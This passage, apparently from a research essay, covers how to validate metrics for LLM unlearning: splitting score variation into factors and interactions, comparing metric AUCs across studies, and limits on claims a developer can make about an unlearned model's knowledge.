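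DeLong's test, a standard paired test, estimates the correlation from the scores. A simple alternative for related models is to repeatedly resample whole training runs, compute both AUCs each time, and see how much their difference varies. Few of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed did anything like this.

### Splitting up the variation in scores

Once the study has scores for many combinations, the evaluator can estimate how much each factor contributes. For one metric, a simple model of a score is

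$$Y = \mu + K + M + D + F + U + (K \times D) + (K \times F) + (K \times U) + \varepsilon$$

In this model, $\mu$ is the overall average, $K$ is the effect of having the facts, $M$, $D$, $F$ and $U$ are the effects of the base model, dataset, question format and unlearning method, and $\varepsilon$ is unexplained variation. The terms in brackets are interactions, which measure how much the effect of having the facts depends on another factor.

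For a good metric, $K$ accounts for most of the variation. A large $D$ means the threshold shifts between datasets. A large $K \times D$ is worse because the gap between models with and without the facts changes between datasets and may reverse.

In the earlier example of a shifted threshold, models with and without the facts scored 0.80 and 0.20 on one dataset, and 0.45 and 0.15 on another. The average score falls by 0.20, from 0.50 on the first dataset to 0.30 on the second. The gap between models with and without the facts shrinks from 0.60 to 0.30, which is the interaction.

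Estimating interactions requires testing the factors in combination. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, did this for unlearning itself, with two models, three methods and four forget sets for biology. One forget set came from WMDP's experts, and another was a list of key facts that GPT-4o mini wrote from a single keyword. These are the WMDP biology scores:

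| Method and forget set | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| RMU, experts' set | 30.9% | 27.8% |
| RMU, keyword set | 45.7% | 71.2% |
| ELM, keyword set | 52.2% | 51.3% |

With RMU, the keyword set removed much of Mistral's score but none of Llama's. With ELM, another unlearning method, it worked about equally well on both models. Someone who had tested the keyword set only on Mistral, or only with ELM, would have wrongly expected it to work with RMU on Llama. How well a metric works can also depend on the combination of model and method.

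The same approach works for comparing metrics, using their AUCs as the data. Three studies have graded the same seven metrics, two on TOFU and one on models that take images and text. Splitting the variation between pairs of studies gives:

| Share of the variation in AUC | The two TOFU studies | Second TOFU study and image study |
|---|---|---|
| Some metrics are better overall | 93% | 44% |
| One study has higher AUCs overall | 3% | 7% |
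| Interaction, including sampling error | 4% | 49% |

Between the TOFU studies, nearly all the variation comes from stable differences between metrics, so either study would be a good guide to the other. When the data and the type of model change, half of the variation comes from metrics that do better in one study and worse in the other, which is called the interaction. A metric's grade in the first study is then a poor guide to its grade in the second, so validity does not transfer. Some of the interaction is noise, and if the image study had 15 models in each group, sampling error could account for up to about half of it. Repeated runs for each combination of metric and study would separate the noise from the real interaction.

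Whether a metric works can also depend on how strongly a method unlearns. Khan and colleagues compared 234 unlearned models with reference models trained only on the retain set. Among models that still did well on the retain set, lower accuracy on the forget set usually meant a closer match to the reference's accuracy on both sets. This relationship reversed among models that stronger unlearning had ruined, where lower forget-set accuracy meant a poorer match.

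Someone about to use a metric on a new dataset will find a prediction of how it will do there more useful than its average over the old ones, because a metric can do well on average and still leave considerable doubt about its next use. Suppose the average AUC on five test datasets is 0.90, the true AUCs vary between datasets with a standard deviation of 0.06, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.037. The 95% interval for the average is about 0.81 to 0.99, while the 95% interval for a sixth dataset of the same general kind is about 0.71 to the maximum of 1.

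### Whether any number of datasets is enough

No finite set of benchmarks can prove that a metric works everywhere. If a metric passes on five datasets chosen at random from some range, its true failure rate in that range could still be as high as 45%, because a metric that fails that often would pass five times in a row about 5% of the time. Lowering that upper limit below 5% would take 59 datasets without a failure. Both figures assume random selection, but researchers don't choose datasets at random. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used random sampling even to choose their questions.

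This rules out claiming that a metric is valid in general, but developers only need to know whether it works for a particular kind of knowledge, model and unlearning method. So a validation study should state which cases it covered, for example "facts with short answers, learned in pretraining, in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, after these four unlearning methods".

It should also explain why the metric should keep working within that range. The truth ratio should work because the effect of a shared sentence pattern cancels out. The same reasoning applies to other datasets with well-matched false answers. It also implies that the ratio is likely to be less reliable where the false answers are easy to rule out or where unlearning has changed the probability of one wording and not another. Looking for those cases directly is a more efficient test than adding another dataset that resembles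 the first.

An explanation can be wrong, and it may stop applying once developers start choosing unlearning methods by their scores on the metric. Mistakes about hazardous knowledge could do serious harm, so the developer should also test the metric on the hazardous subject itself, using the best available model that lacks that knowledge.

### What a developer may claim

Each kind of evidence supports a different statement about an unlearned model:

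| Evidence | Justified claim |
|---|---|
| A low score from a metric nobody has checked on this kind of data | "The model scores this low on this test." |
| The metric also separates models with and without the facts on another benchmark | The same, plus "The metric has worked on that benchmark." |
| The metric and its cut-off work unchanged on several other datasets, including pretrained facts | "For knowledge of these kinds, a score this low usually means that the model doesn't show the knowledge." |
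| The metric also detects hidden facts, including after unfamiliar unlearning methods | "The model probably doesn't hold the knowledge in a form that the recovery methods we tried can reach." |
| The metric also works on the subject in question, and the model scores and relearns like a filtered reference | "On these tests, the model behaves like one that read little or nothing about the subject." |

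The second row describes a developer who uses extraction strength on hazardous biology today. The metric worked well on TOFU's fictitious authors, but no published test shows that it distinguishes models that know hazardous biology from models that don't.

Even the last row doesn't justify calling the model safe. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on biology questions when given a passage containing the answer, so a model that has never learned a hazardous fact can still help someone who supplies it.
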